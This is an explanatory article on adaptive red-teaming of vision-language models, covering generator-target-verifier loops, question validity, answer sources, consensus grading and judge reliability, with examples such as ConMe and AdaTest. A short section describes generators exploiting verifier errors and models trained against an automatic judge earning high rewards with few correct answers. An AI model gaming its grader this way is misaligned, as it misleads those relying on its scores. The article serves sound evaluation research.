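# Adaptive red-teaming of vision-language models by rewriting test items from the target's failures

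## What adaptive testing of vision-language models is

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Developers use these models in assistants for people with poor sight, in robots and in software agents, where misreading an image can lead to a wrong action. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In adaptive red-teaming, a second model writes questions about images for the model under test, called the target model, and uses the target's mistakes to write later questions. The target's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, stay fixed during the test.

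Most of this testing uses visual question answering, in which the model receives an image and a question about it and replies in its own words. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a cat in a tie. When asked whether the cat looks happy, three models of the time answered no, which is the reference answer. When asked how many cartoon drawings are on the tie, they answered one, one and two, but there are four.

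A test item consists of an image, a question, a reference answer (here, four) and a grading rule, which determines, for instance, whether "4" and "four drawings" both count as right. A valid item is well formed, can be answered from the image and has one defensible answer. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because answering it doesn't require the image, and "What is the person doing?" is invalid when the photograph shows several people doing different things. Both examples come from Sheng and colleagues.

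### Why a fixed test wears out

For years the standard test in this field was VQA v2, a fixed dataset of photographs and questions. *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy on it rose from about 50% to 76%. People score about 81% under its grading rule, because they do not always agree with one another. With models so close to that ceiling, a gap of a point or two between them is weak evidence about which is better at vision. Language tests reached their ceiling faster. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that this took less than a year for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

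The high scores did not mean that the models had mastered the task. Sheng and colleagues collected new questions about photographs from the same source as those in VQA v2. UNITER-Large scored 73.6% on VQA v2 but 29.7% on the new questions, while people scored 89%, better than on the old ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since one strong system had already answered every new question incorrectly. But UNITER-Large's score fell by more than 40 points even though it was not that system.

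Items from a public test can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then answer them correctly from memory. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier robustness tests reused the validation split of VQA v2, which the best models had trained or tuned on.

A fixed test also covers only the weaknesses its makers thought of. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *FuzzingRL* that someone must suspect a shortcoming before building a benchmark for it. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* that people tend to ask about the prominent objects in a picture and pass over small details. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, takes nearly the opposite view, that people excel at inventing unexpected failures that automatic edits would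 miss. But the survey compares people with mechanical edits, whereas Jain and colleagues argue for a trained question-writer. Their experiments include no baseline in which a person writes questions against the live target, so the results do not show whether people or trained models find more of the unexpected failures.

### The five steps and the three roles

An adaptive test needs a generator, which writes or rewrites test items, a target model, which answers them, and a verifier, which judges the result. The verifier can be a model, a group of models or a person. Names vary: Jain and colleagues speak of a questioner, an answerer and a verifier, and Xu and colleagues call their generator a fuzzing model, for reasons that go back to software testing. The work runs in a cycle:

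1. Propose: the generator receives an image and writes a question about it.
2. Answer: the target model receives the image and the question and replies.
3. Verify: the verifier decides whether the item is valid and, separately, whether the reply is right.
4. Record: the system stores the item, the reply and both judgements.
5. Rewrite: the generator uses the record to produce the next item, and the cycle starts again.

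The two judgements in the third step, whether the item is valid and whether the target's reply is correct, have to be made separately, because a wrong reply to a meaningless question is not a failure of the target. The usual measure, the failure rate, is the share of valid items that the target answers wrongly. Suppose the generator writes 100 items, 80 of them are valid, and the target answers 20 of those wrongly. The failure rate is 25%. If the verifier skipped the validity check and marked every reply to the 20 invalid items as wrong, the measured rate would be 40%, and a generator rewarded for failures would learn to write more invalid items.

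Chen, Muyang and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST-VLM*, use the same kind of loop to look for harmful output.

### Two reasons to rewrite an item

When the target passes an item, the generator can make it harder. Jain and colleagues show how their generator's questions about a single image changed during training. Early questions were short and named the object. Later ones located it relative to other things, and the last ones described only its appearance, such as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements", so the target had to work out which object the question was about before it could answer. Xu and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a request to count the cars in a picture becomes a request to say how many there would be if 20 more arrived. Models often get the second version wrong, but it adds a hypothetical and a sum to the counting, so a wrong answer no longer shows that the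 model miscounted the cars.

When the target fails an item, the tester can vary the item to see how far the failure extends; making it harder would teach the tester little. In the cat's tie example, the generator can reword the question about the number of drawings, ask about another small detail of the same tie, or ask for a count of small things in a different photograph. If the target answers correctly once the wording changes, the original phrasing caused the failure. Xu and colleagues saw answers flip when "closer to you" became "closer to the camera", though the two mean the same in context. If the errors persist across wordings and images, and the items are valid, the tester has found a capability gap, a kind of task on which the target fails repeatedly. An apparent failure that comes from the item, the image, the grading or chance is an artefact.

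Varying a failed item can also show where a weakness begins. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, models counted up to five objects fairly reliably but did much worse beyond that, which no single failed item could have revealed. Datasets written by hand tend to lack such close variants. Sheng and colleagues let their annotators finish with an image as soon as one question had fooled the model, which produces mostly separate failures.

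### Where past failures are stored

The system has to store the target's past mistakes so that they can influence later questions, and where it stores them affects what the loop can learn and what a tester can inspect afterwards.

The simplest store is the item itself. The generator edits the latest version of a question, and whatever made that version difficult carries over into the next. When the system drops the item, it keeps nothing from it.

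A second store is the generator's prompt, or a memory that the system copies into it. ConMe, an earlier method that Jain and colleagues use as a baseline, works in two turns. The generator first writes some questions, then uses the target's replies to write new ones. A tester can read such a record and delete parts of it, but the generator loses its improvement once the record is gone.

The remaining option is to train the generator on the record, so that past failures change its weights. The generator can then apply what it has learned to new images without any new replies from the target. However, people can't tell what it has learned by reading the weights, and what it has learned can be too specific to one target. Jain and colleagues combine two stores by training the weights and also keeping, for each image, a memory bank of the questions that the target got wrong. The generator gets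 less reward for a new question that closely resembles one in the bank.

They also tracked the failure rate as the number of questions grew. It stayed flat for an untrained generator, for ConMe and for a generator trained once on existing benchmarks, but rose for the two methods that kept updating the generator's weights from the target's failures. This suggests that storing failures in the weights works better than using a prompt that covers a single exchange. They did not test a prompt that accumulates failures over thousands of images, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

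### Closed loops, open loops and refreshed tests

Testing is closed-loop if the target's past answers affect which questions the generator produces next, and open-loop otherwise. A program that fills templates from a library of objects is open-loop no matter how many questions it produces, because they would be the same for any target.

Papers use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" differently. Jain and colleagues call ConMe "open-loop" because the generator's weights never change. By the definition above, ConMe is a short closed loop because its second round of questions depends on the target's replies to the first. The same generator can also be used in both kinds of test. Xu and colleagues trained theirs in a closed loop against one target. They then froze it, had it write a single set of questions, and gave that set to several other models, for which the test was open-loop.

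Refreshed benchmarks, such as MMBench-Live, periodically replace old material with new to counter leakage. Refreshing alone does not make a test adaptive, because the new photographs and questions are not necessarily aimed at a given model's weaknesses.

### From random characters to written questions

The idea of attacking a program with generated input comes from software engineering. During a storm in the late 1980s, noise on a telephone line added stray characters to the commands a researcher was typing from home, and ordinary programs crashed. Following this accident, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, deliberately fed random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. Between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung on each version they tested. The technique is called fuzzing after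 their generator, fuzz, which did not use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Later fuzzers such as AFL did, as Xu and colleagues recount, by measuring which parts of the program's code each input reached and using that to guide further changes to the input.

Failures are easier to detect in fuzzing than in tests of vision-language models. Miller and colleagues could see when a program crashed without having to judge whether its output was correct. A model that miscounts the drawings on a tie replies as fluently as one that counts them correctly, so detecting the error requires a source for the correct answer.

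At first, people wrote the adaptive test items. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) showed writers a question-answering system's predictions and an interpretation of them, so that they could edit their questions until the system failed. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to several rounds. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Writers tried to fool the model, and at least two other people checked each success. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and started another round against it. They described the result as a "moving post", in contrast to a fixed benchmark on which models eventually score near the maximum. Dynabench, a web platform built by Kiela and colleagues, offered the same procedure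 for four language tasks and treated the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of its quality.

Two groups applied the method to images in 2021. Li and colleagues followed the design of Nie and colleagues most closely, with three rounds and retraining between them, and collected 243,000 questions on 37,900 images. The two groups' results differed. The error rates below count only mistakes that other people checked.

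| Round | Nie and colleagues (text): error rate | Mean tries | Li and colleagues (images): error rate | Mean tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 35.2% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 49.0% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 34.4% | 1.6 |

The language models became harder to fool, although part of the change may come from the rules. Writers had at most five tries per passage in the first round and ten afterwards, and every extra unsuccessful try lowers the error rate. The models that answered questions about images did not become harder to fool. Li and colleagues suspect that the annotators learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models became resistant, and they attribute the drop in the third round to film stills, which mostly show people. In both projects the model under attack changed between rounds, whereas the target in the loops described above stays fixed.

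Sheng and colleagues ran a single round on Dynabench against the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge. Annotators wrote 208,932 questions and claimed that the model answered 85,537 of them incorrectly. Other annotators confirmed 75,571 of these claims, leaving about 12% unconfirmed. The published dataset contains 46,807 of the questions. The challenge winner scored 13.9% on the test portion, while a separately trained model of the same design scored 30.0%. This may mean that the question writers had partly learned the quirks of one model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about language tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

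The work was slow, averaging a little over five tries and nearly three and a half minutes per confirmed failure, or more than 4,000 hours for the whole collection. Automatic methods of the time were no real substitute because they mostly swapped words for synonyms, and a swap that is harmless in a sentence can spoil a question about a picture. For example, "window" and "skylight" are close in meaning, but a photograph may contain one and not the other. People still write adversarial items where models lack good tests, as *AUDITA* (2026) does for questions about sound recordings.

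In later systems, a model writes the test items. *Trick Me If You Can* had already suggested training models to imitate the edits people make when they try to break a system. Jain et al. and Xu et al. instead train a generator directly on the target's failures, and both also use a model for much of the checking that annotators used to do by eye.

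## Setting the rules: valid questions, correct answers and grading

Before the loop starts, its builder has to choose the images, the skills to cover, the rule for valid questions and the source of correct answers. If any of these changes during the run, a rise in the failure rate may come from that change rather than from better questions.

### Images and skills

Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both take their photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Jain and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and they note that the failures they found are specific to one combination of target and image collection. Running the loop on photographs of kitchens and streets gives little evidence about how the same model reads X-rays. For one experiment in *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) filtered their images by number of objects, variety of objects and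 amount of fine detail, removing pictures too simple or too crowded to yield a good question. A filter like this can change the failure rate before the generator has written anything, so testers should publish it with their results.

Researchers can define the list of skills before or after the run. Xu and colleagues fixed 24 skills in advance, such as colour, occlusion, counting and reading text, and evaluated each generator on one question per image and skill. Jain and colleagues generated the questions first, then used a model to name the skills that each valid question required and a clustering program to merge those names into about a hundred categories.

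A list of skills made in advance guarantees that those skills are covered, but it has the same blind spots as a fixed test. Without a list, the generator concentrates on the skills where failures are easiest to find. The generators that Jain and colleagues rewarded for making the target fail asked few or no questions about six skills that the comparison methods had covered, including cloud detection and matching captions to images. The target failed about 28% of the questions on those skills, so the trained generators missed real, though milder, weaknesses. A tester who needs to assess a particular skill has to put it on the list, but can still label the questions afterwards to find skills that the list lacks.

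### What makes a question valid

Jain and colleagues count a question as valid only if it meets four criteria. Take a photograph of a kitchen table with a red mug beside the kettle and a blue mug by the window. The item asks "What colour is the mug beside the kettle?", the reference answer is "red", and the grading rule accepts any shade of red. Each criterion can fail separately:

| Criterion | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
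|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The question is well formed | "What colour mug the beside is kettle?" |
| Atomic | It stands alone and asks one thing | "What colour is the mug beside the kettle, and how many spoons are there?" |
| Grounded in the image | The answer requires information that the image contains | "What do people usually drink from a mug?" |
| Objective | It has one unambiguous answer | "Which mug is nicer?" |

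The two-part question is hard to grade because a reply with the right colour and the wrong number of spoons is only partly right. Atomicity also rules out questions that depend on an earlier one, such as "And the other mug?". The generator in this system can produce such questions because it writes all its questions about an image in a single pass.

Jain and colleagues define atomic questions as "non-compositional", but some of the questions they praise seem compositional. One asks what traffic light is immediately left of a train and "south-west of the stop sign above it". The target has to find the train, the sign and the lights and combine their positions. If questions like this are valid, "atomic" can only mean that a question asks for one thing, however many steps the answer takes. A tester who wants to trace each failure to a single skill needs a stricter rule. The traffic light question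 may not be objective either, since compass directions have no fixed meaning in a photograph and it is unclear whether the answer should be a colour, a position or a type of light.

Grounding can fail in two ways. One is that the question can be answered without the image, like the one about what people drink from a mug. The other is that the image doesn't contain the answer, as with "What brand is the kettle?" when the label faces the wall. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a park bench with a question asking for the park's name, which the picture doesn't show. Human annotators preferred the reply that said so. A tester can discard unanswerable questions as invalid or keep them with "cannot tell" as the reference answer, but has to decide beforehand, because the choice determines whether a target that guesses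 a name has failed.

The share of unanswerable questions varies widely between generators. In tests by Xu and colleagues, people judged 4.5% of GPT-4o's questions and 7.75% of those from their trained generator unanswerable from the image. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model they trained to make that generator, was 100% before training.

Grading by exact comparison works for counts and short pieces of text, but it would mark "couch" wrong if the reference answer was "sofa". Liu and colleagues instead use an automatic judge that decides only whether two answers differ in meaning, though the judge adds another possible source of error.

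### Where the correct answers come from

People can answer almost any valid question about an everyday photograph, but *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes human judgement as costly, slow and often inconsistent between annotators. One way to save time is to have people check a model's proposed answers. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, marked the answer right or wrong, and corrected it where necessary. Two or three annotators judged each item independently, and their judgements agreed 98.3% of the time. Seeing the same proposed answer may lead several annotators to make the same mistake, so their accuracy could be lower than their agreement rate.

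Agreement among annotators also depends on the question. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), annotators compared how strongly two images expressed a value, and any two annotators agreed only 54% of the time. Adding more annotators would not give such a question a single defensible answer.

Using a stronger model as the verifier is much faster. Jain and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking to check targets with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their system stores no reference answer, so the verifier has to judge each reply from the image. Each check needs only some computation, so it is practical to judge thousands of questions during training. But the verifier will pass a wrong reply if it misreads the image the same way the target does, and it will fail a correct reply if only the verifier misreads the image. All the targets came from the same Qwen series as the verifier, which makes shared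 misreadings more likely.

This source is also unavailable when the target is among the best models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the amount of data with known correct answers that an evaluation needs, even with statistical correction for the judge's bias.

Answers known by construction avoid the problem, since no model has to read the image to produce them. A program that renders a scene with seven birds in a tree already has the correct count. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses a simulated grid world in this way to test whether model judges describe events correctly. Once the simulator exists, producing more answers takes almost no extra work. However, the generator can ask only about facts recorded in the scene description, and Xu and colleagues object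 that tests built from templates and synthetic objects transfer poorly to real images.

Controlled edits keep the real image and change one fact in it, so that the correct answer changes in a known way. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) kept only items where the edit exactly reversed the correct verdict and a check of the pixels confirmed this. This left 100 items from a set of charts and 104 from a set of visual illusions and similar images, but only 16 and 22 from two sets of mathematics and science questions. Constructing items therefore gives the most dependable answers but covers the narrowest range of questions. It suits a calibration set, a fixed group of items for checking the other graders, better than an open-ended search.

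### Agreement among reference models

In AuditDM, a system from Google and Johns Hopkins University, Liu and colleagues use the consensus of several models as the source of correct answers. To examine a single target, AuditDM gives each generated item to the target and to a separate group of reference models from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. When the reference models agree, AuditDM treats their answer as correct and counts a failure if the target's answer differs from it in meaning. The generator learns only from these failures. No one has to label the items, but several models must be run on each one.

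The rule assumes that when the reference models agree, the question probably makes sense and the image probably answers it. This assumption replaces a separate validity check. The rule also assumes that the target is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong. A manual check by Liu and colleagues confirmed most, but not all, of the resulting failures.

The assumption about answerable questions fails when models make the same guess. For example, they may all answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana inside an opaque bag. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six items on which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. The six items were chosen for this behaviour, so they show that it happens, but not how often.

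*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) gives better evidence on how often a lone model is right. It compared 17 vision-language models from eight families. The best model was right and the majority wrong on 2.5% of questions from VQA v2, 1.5% in a test of reading text in images, and 6.5% in a test of multi-step questions. AuditDM's assumption fails only if every reference model is wrong, which should happen less often still, so the assumption looks reasonable for ordinary questions. It is weaker when the target is better than its references. It is also weaker among the items AuditDM flags, because the target disagreed with the other models on all of them.

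A more basic limit is that the rule cannot find failures that the reference models share with the target. Suppose a photograph shows seven birds, and the target and all the reference models answer six. The answers match, so AuditDM records no failure and the generator gets no reward for the question. If the reference models split between six and seven, the generator has no consensus to learn from. Over time it moves towards questions that separate the target from the references and away from questions that they all get wrong. A longer search will not help, because shared failures look like successes. This is acceptable for someone choosing between two models, but someone asking whether any current model can count birds could get a misleadingly good result.

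Models often fail on the same questions. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 17,000 visual questions. In each pair of models, both were wrong on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. When both failed, GPT-5 assigned the same cause to both failures in 71–76% of cases. Failures with the same cause can still produce different wrong answers, so a consensus rule would miss only some of these shared failures.

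Adding more reference models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On VQA v2, Bugaud found a correlation of 0.67 between the errors of models in the same family and 0.53 between those of models in different families. He estimated that the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters. Kohli found a similar result for text. Nine language models judged 1,000 pairs of statements, each labelled by 100 people, and were worth about two independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of those (90.9%). People disagreed on many of the pairs, so unanimity may be more reliable for a clear question about a picture.

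Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much a comparison can hide. They consider two models that each accept or reject the same claims. The rate at which both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the target wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a reference model wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims, so comparing them hides one in twenty of the target's errors. With ρ at 0.3, which is typical of what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both are wrong on about 2.5%, and the comparison hides a quarter.

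The formula suggests two remedies, using reference models that are more accurate or ones whose errors are less like the target's. Builders often attempt the second by choosing models from a different family. In experiments with 15 language models, Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation under both methods, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under one and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under the other. If this carries over to images, builders should give accuracy priority over a different developer when choosing reference models.

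Some shared errors can be caught without knowing the correct answer. The tester asks each model both "Are there more than six birds?" and "Are there six birds or fewer?". A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models that face 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of the ten, their contradictory answers reveal those six errors. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the errors go undetected. The number of pairs on which both models contradict themselves is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors.

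### How reliable the graders are

Whichever source a builder chooses, a model usually does much of the grading. Xu and colleagues ask GPT-4o five times whether the target's reply is correct, incorrect or a response to an unanswerable question, and how confident it is. They accept a label if at least four runs agree on it and each of those runs reports confidence of 0.90 or more. A person decides the remaining cases. Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compute their final scores and compared its verdicts with those of five crowd workers per item. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, compares GPT-5.2 with human annotators on whether a model's description of a puzzle identifies its contents correctly.

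| Grader | What it judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, confident cases (Xu and colleagues) | Reply correct, incorrect or question unanswerable | 88.12% |
| GPT-4o, remaining cases (Xu and colleagues) | The same | 61.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Jain and colleagues) | Question valid or not (2,000 samples) | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Jain and colleagues) | Target failed or not (1,200 samples) | 75% |
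| GPT-5.2 (*VRIQ*) | Description correct or not (1,045 samples) | 92.8% |

The gap between the two GPT-4o figures shows that the confidence rule sorts cases usefully and that people are needed for the uncertain ones. But about one in eight of the labels the system accepts without human review conflicts with human judgement. Asking the same model five times measures its consistency, so if it misreads a picture the same way each time, it will be confident in a wrong answer.

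Jain and colleagues describe their agreement as strong, but the 80% for validity is weaker evidence than the 75% for failures. Gemini judged about 83% of their trained generator's questions valid. If people also called 83% valid, two graders assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time. For failures, chance agreement would be near 50%, because the target failed about half the questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It is 0.86 for the GPT-5.2 comparison in *VRIQ*, but the task there was narrow, and a grader that does well on it may do worse on questions a generator invents.

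Other work from 2026 helps to explain the errors. Zou and colleagues gave models two answers to a question about an image and asked which was better. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1 percentage point on one benchmark and 3 on another. The models tended to prefer the more detailed answer, even when it was wrong. In one example, involving a park bench, a model chose an answer that invented a name for the park, although the same model, when asked directly, had correctly replied that the name was not visible.

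Park and colleagues measured this gap between seeing and judging by pairing a correct response with a copy in which they had changed only a visual detail, such as a colour or a count. Two judges, each with 7 billion parameters, failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% and 23.5% of cases. In more than half of these errors, the judge gave the right answer when asked about the detail directly. This suggests that a verifier should answer the question itself before it sees the target's reply and then compare the two, although this would not help with details the verifier cannot see.

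Newer judges do better. Khanbayov and Kurban had nine models score a correct explanation and a copy containing one false claim about the image. GPT-4o, the grader that Xu and colleagues use, gave the correct version the higher score 65% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the most recent of the nine, did so 87% of the time, while a judge that ignored the image could expect at most 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban also caution against a popular check in which the tester edits the image and sees whether the verdict changes. On one small dataset, Llama-3.2-Vision scored zero on that check but spotted the false claim in the unedited image every time, so relying on the check alone would have ruled out a capable grader.

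### Why the final score needs a different grader

A generator rewarded for making the target fail will also exploit mistakes by the verifier, the model that decides whether an answer is wrong. Suppose the verifier miscounts large groups of objects. The target correctly answers that there are seven birds, but the verifier counts six and marks the answer wrong. The generator is rewarded, so it writes more questions about large groups. If the same verifier computes the final score, its mistakes will also inflate the reported failure rate. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a similar problem with text, in which models trained against an automatic judge of reasoning earned nearly perfect rewards although few of their answers were correct. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of judges for systems that assist people with impaired vision, warns against using such judges to evaluate models or supply rewards without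 checking the judges first.

For this reason Jain and colleagues take the reward from Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking and the final score from Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in training. An item that exploits a quirk of the Qwen model will often score poorly with Gemini. Using a different model for the final score removes only the errors that the two models don't share, and Gemini's scores still sometimes differ from people's judgments. Xu and colleagues instead have people score the final results.

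To measure how many real failures AuditDM finds, Liu and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 label the items, and people settle the disagreements. This concentrates human effort where the models differ, but nobody reviews an error that both models make. Agreement between model judges is weak protection against such errors. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, three vision-language judges agreed with one another 74% of the time, yet the best of them reached a kappa of only 0.30 with the human majority. One cause was that the judges rarely called ties. People rated the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of the judges did so in only 5. To catch a shared tendency like this, people also have to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

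## Rewriting test items by prompting, without training

The form of adaptive testing that needs the fewest resources leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The system records the target's replies, copies some of them into the generator's prompt and asks for new questions. Any model that accepts images and long instructions can serve as the generator, including commercial models that testers cannot train. The generator can use only the past results that fit in its prompt, so the test depends heavily on what the system stores and which cases it shows the generator.

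### The loop step by step

1. Fix the conditions. Keep the images, validity criteria, grading rule and verifier the same for the whole run, along with the generator's instructions and the target's version and settings.
2. Write the first questions. The generator receives an image and writes several questions with reference answers, without seeing any results.
3. Query the target. Put each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier questions can't help or mislead the target.
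4. Verify. The verifier decides whether the item is valid and then whether the reply is right.
5. Store the attempt: the item, the target's full answer, both verdicts and a suspected cause, such as "counted a reflection". Note also which earlier item the question came from and how the generator changed it.
6. Choose past cases for the next prompt. Include failures, some passes, and rejected items with the reason for rejection.
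7. Rewrite. The generator takes one past case and makes one change. After a pass, the change should make the question harder. After a failure, it should test the suspected cause.
8. Return to step 3, or stop. Stop when the search budget (the number of questions or target queries allowed) runs out, or when several rounds in a row bring no new kind of failure.

The suspected cause is a guess, usually produced by the generator, but it is worth storing because the next rewrite can test it.

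Existing systems choose past cases in different ways. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) puts seven past tests in each prompt by default. It chooses them based on how badly the target did, for variety and partly at random, and tends to place the worst failures last, where they influence the output most. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models for unsafe behaviour, includes short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores. Both keep the prompt short however long the run lasts.

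### Five ways to rewrite a question

The earlier kitchen photograph shows a red mug beside the kettle and a blue mug by the window. The target has correctly answered "What colour is the mug beside the kettle?"

| Move | Rewritten question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finer detail | What colour is the handle of the mug beside the kettle? | The handle may be too small to see or face away |
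| Indirect reference | What colour is the mug beside the object used for boiling water? | A saucepan also fits the description |
| Added condition | What colour is the mug that is beside the kettle and has a spoon in it? | No mug may meet both conditions |
| Negation | What colour is the mug that is not beside the kettle? | A third mug in the background also qualifies |
| Changed viewpoint | Which mug is closer to someone standing at the window? | The picture may not show the distances clearly |

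The negated question has a new reference answer, blue, which the verifier must check like any other. The last question tests colour differently, because the target must also locate objects in the room. If the generator combined two moves and the target failed, the tester couldn't tell which move caused the failure.

### Four rounds on a street photograph

This example is invented. Three bicycles lean against a railing in front of a shop. The first two from the left have baskets, and the shop window reflects one of them. A woman facing the camera stands between the second and third bicycles.

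| Round | Move | Question | Reference answer | Target's reply | Stored verdict and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | How many bicycles are leaning against the railing? | Three | Three | Valid, right |
| 2 | Finer detail | How many of the bicycles leaning against the railing have a basket? | Two | Three | Valid, wrong; may have counted the reflection |
| 3 | Changed viewpoint | How many bicycles to the left of the woman have a basket? | Two | None | Rejected as ambiguous |
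| 4 | Added condition | Not counting reflections, how many of the bicycles leaning against the railing have a basket? | Two | Two | Valid, right; fits the suspected cause |

The third question has two defensible answers. Two bicycles with baskets stand to the woman's left in the picture, but she faces the camera, so the only bicycle on her own left is a third one, which has no basket. The verifier has to reject the question whatever the target replies. The generator then receives the reason and can avoid using "left of" with people, whose own left may differ from the left of the picture. Excluding the rejected question, the target has failed one of three valid questions.

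Round 4 supports the idea that the target counted a reflection, but the new wording also gives the target a hint, and one correct reply could be luck. A better test would use other photographs with shop windows, mirrors or puddles and ask about them without mentioning reflections.

### ConMe: one rewrite based on the target's answers

*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), short for "Confuse Me", is an early version of this loop with only one rewrite. It used GPT-4V as the generator and four smaller open models as targets, on 919 photographs. GPT-4V and the targets first described each photograph. GPT-4V then received all the descriptions and wrote ten questions about details that appeared only in its own description. For each question, it supplied a correct answer and five wrong ones.

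The targets answered these questions in their own words. Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-4V and asked it to write ten new questions that the targets would find "even more challenging". For scoring, each target chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Discarding every item that all four targets got right left 24,347 items.

The second prompt lists the targets' answers but doesn't mark which were wrong. GPT-4V had to work that out by comparing them with its own reference answers from earlier in the conversation. The prompt also doesn't request an explanation of the targets' mistakes.

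Rewriting made the questions only slightly harder. Averaged over the four targets and three groups of images, accuracy fell from 77.7% in the first round to 73.8% in the second. Discarding the questions that all four targets got right lowered accuracy to 56.8% in the second round and 55.1% in the first. Most of ConMe's difficulty therefore comes from this filtering. The four-point drop may not be due to including the targets' answers in the second prompt, because that prompt also asked for harder questions, and Huang and colleagues ran no second round without the answers.

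Human reviewers found errors in about 20% of the items they checked. Removing those items hardly changed average accuracy. GPT-4V got 18% of the checked items wrong, although it had written their reference answers. A model can therefore write a sound question and still fail to answer it, which is another reason to use a separate verifier.

### Letting a person steer

Unlike ConMe, which runs without anyone looking at the questions, Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool AdaTest lets a person decide which tests are worth following up. It tests language models, such as classifiers that label a restaurant review positive or negative. GPT-3 proposes 25 to 150 new tests for each prompt. The tool runs them on the target, sorts them by how close the target came to failing, and shows the person the top few. The person accepts the valid ones and groups them by topic, and the tool puts some of them in the next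 prompt.

The tests that one user collected for Ribeiro and Lundberg show how this search moves toward worse failures. The target was a sentiment classifier, and every test was a complaint that it should have labelled negative. The classifier assigned "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. That probability rose to 0.28 for a pizza complaint that used "I didn't think", to 0.6 for the same kind of complaint about Thai escargot, and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

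The target called only the last two complaints positive, but the earlier rise to 0.28 had already shown which kind of wording weakened it. A tester who saw only right-or-wrong verdicts would have missed this early sign. For a vision-language model that returns only text, a tester could ask the same question ten times and use the share of wrong answers as a score, but this takes ten times as many queries.

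Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten people with a background in machine learning search for failures for eight minutes per task. With AdaTest, they found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, a tool in which people write tests from templates. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with an interface in which they wrote every test themselves. In both comparisons, only AdaTest users had a language model writing tests for them, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from feeding past failures back.

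AdaVision, presented in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), applies the idea to images, and its study comes closer to answering that question. A person types a topic, such as "stop sign". The tool finds matching pictures among five billion from the web and runs the target on them, and the person marks some results as pass, fail or off-topic. The next search combines the topic with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, so it returns pictures that resemble them. When a topic stops turning up failures, GPT-3 suggests others, using the topics that produced the most failures as examples. The task stays the same throughout, and only the choice of picture changes from round to round.

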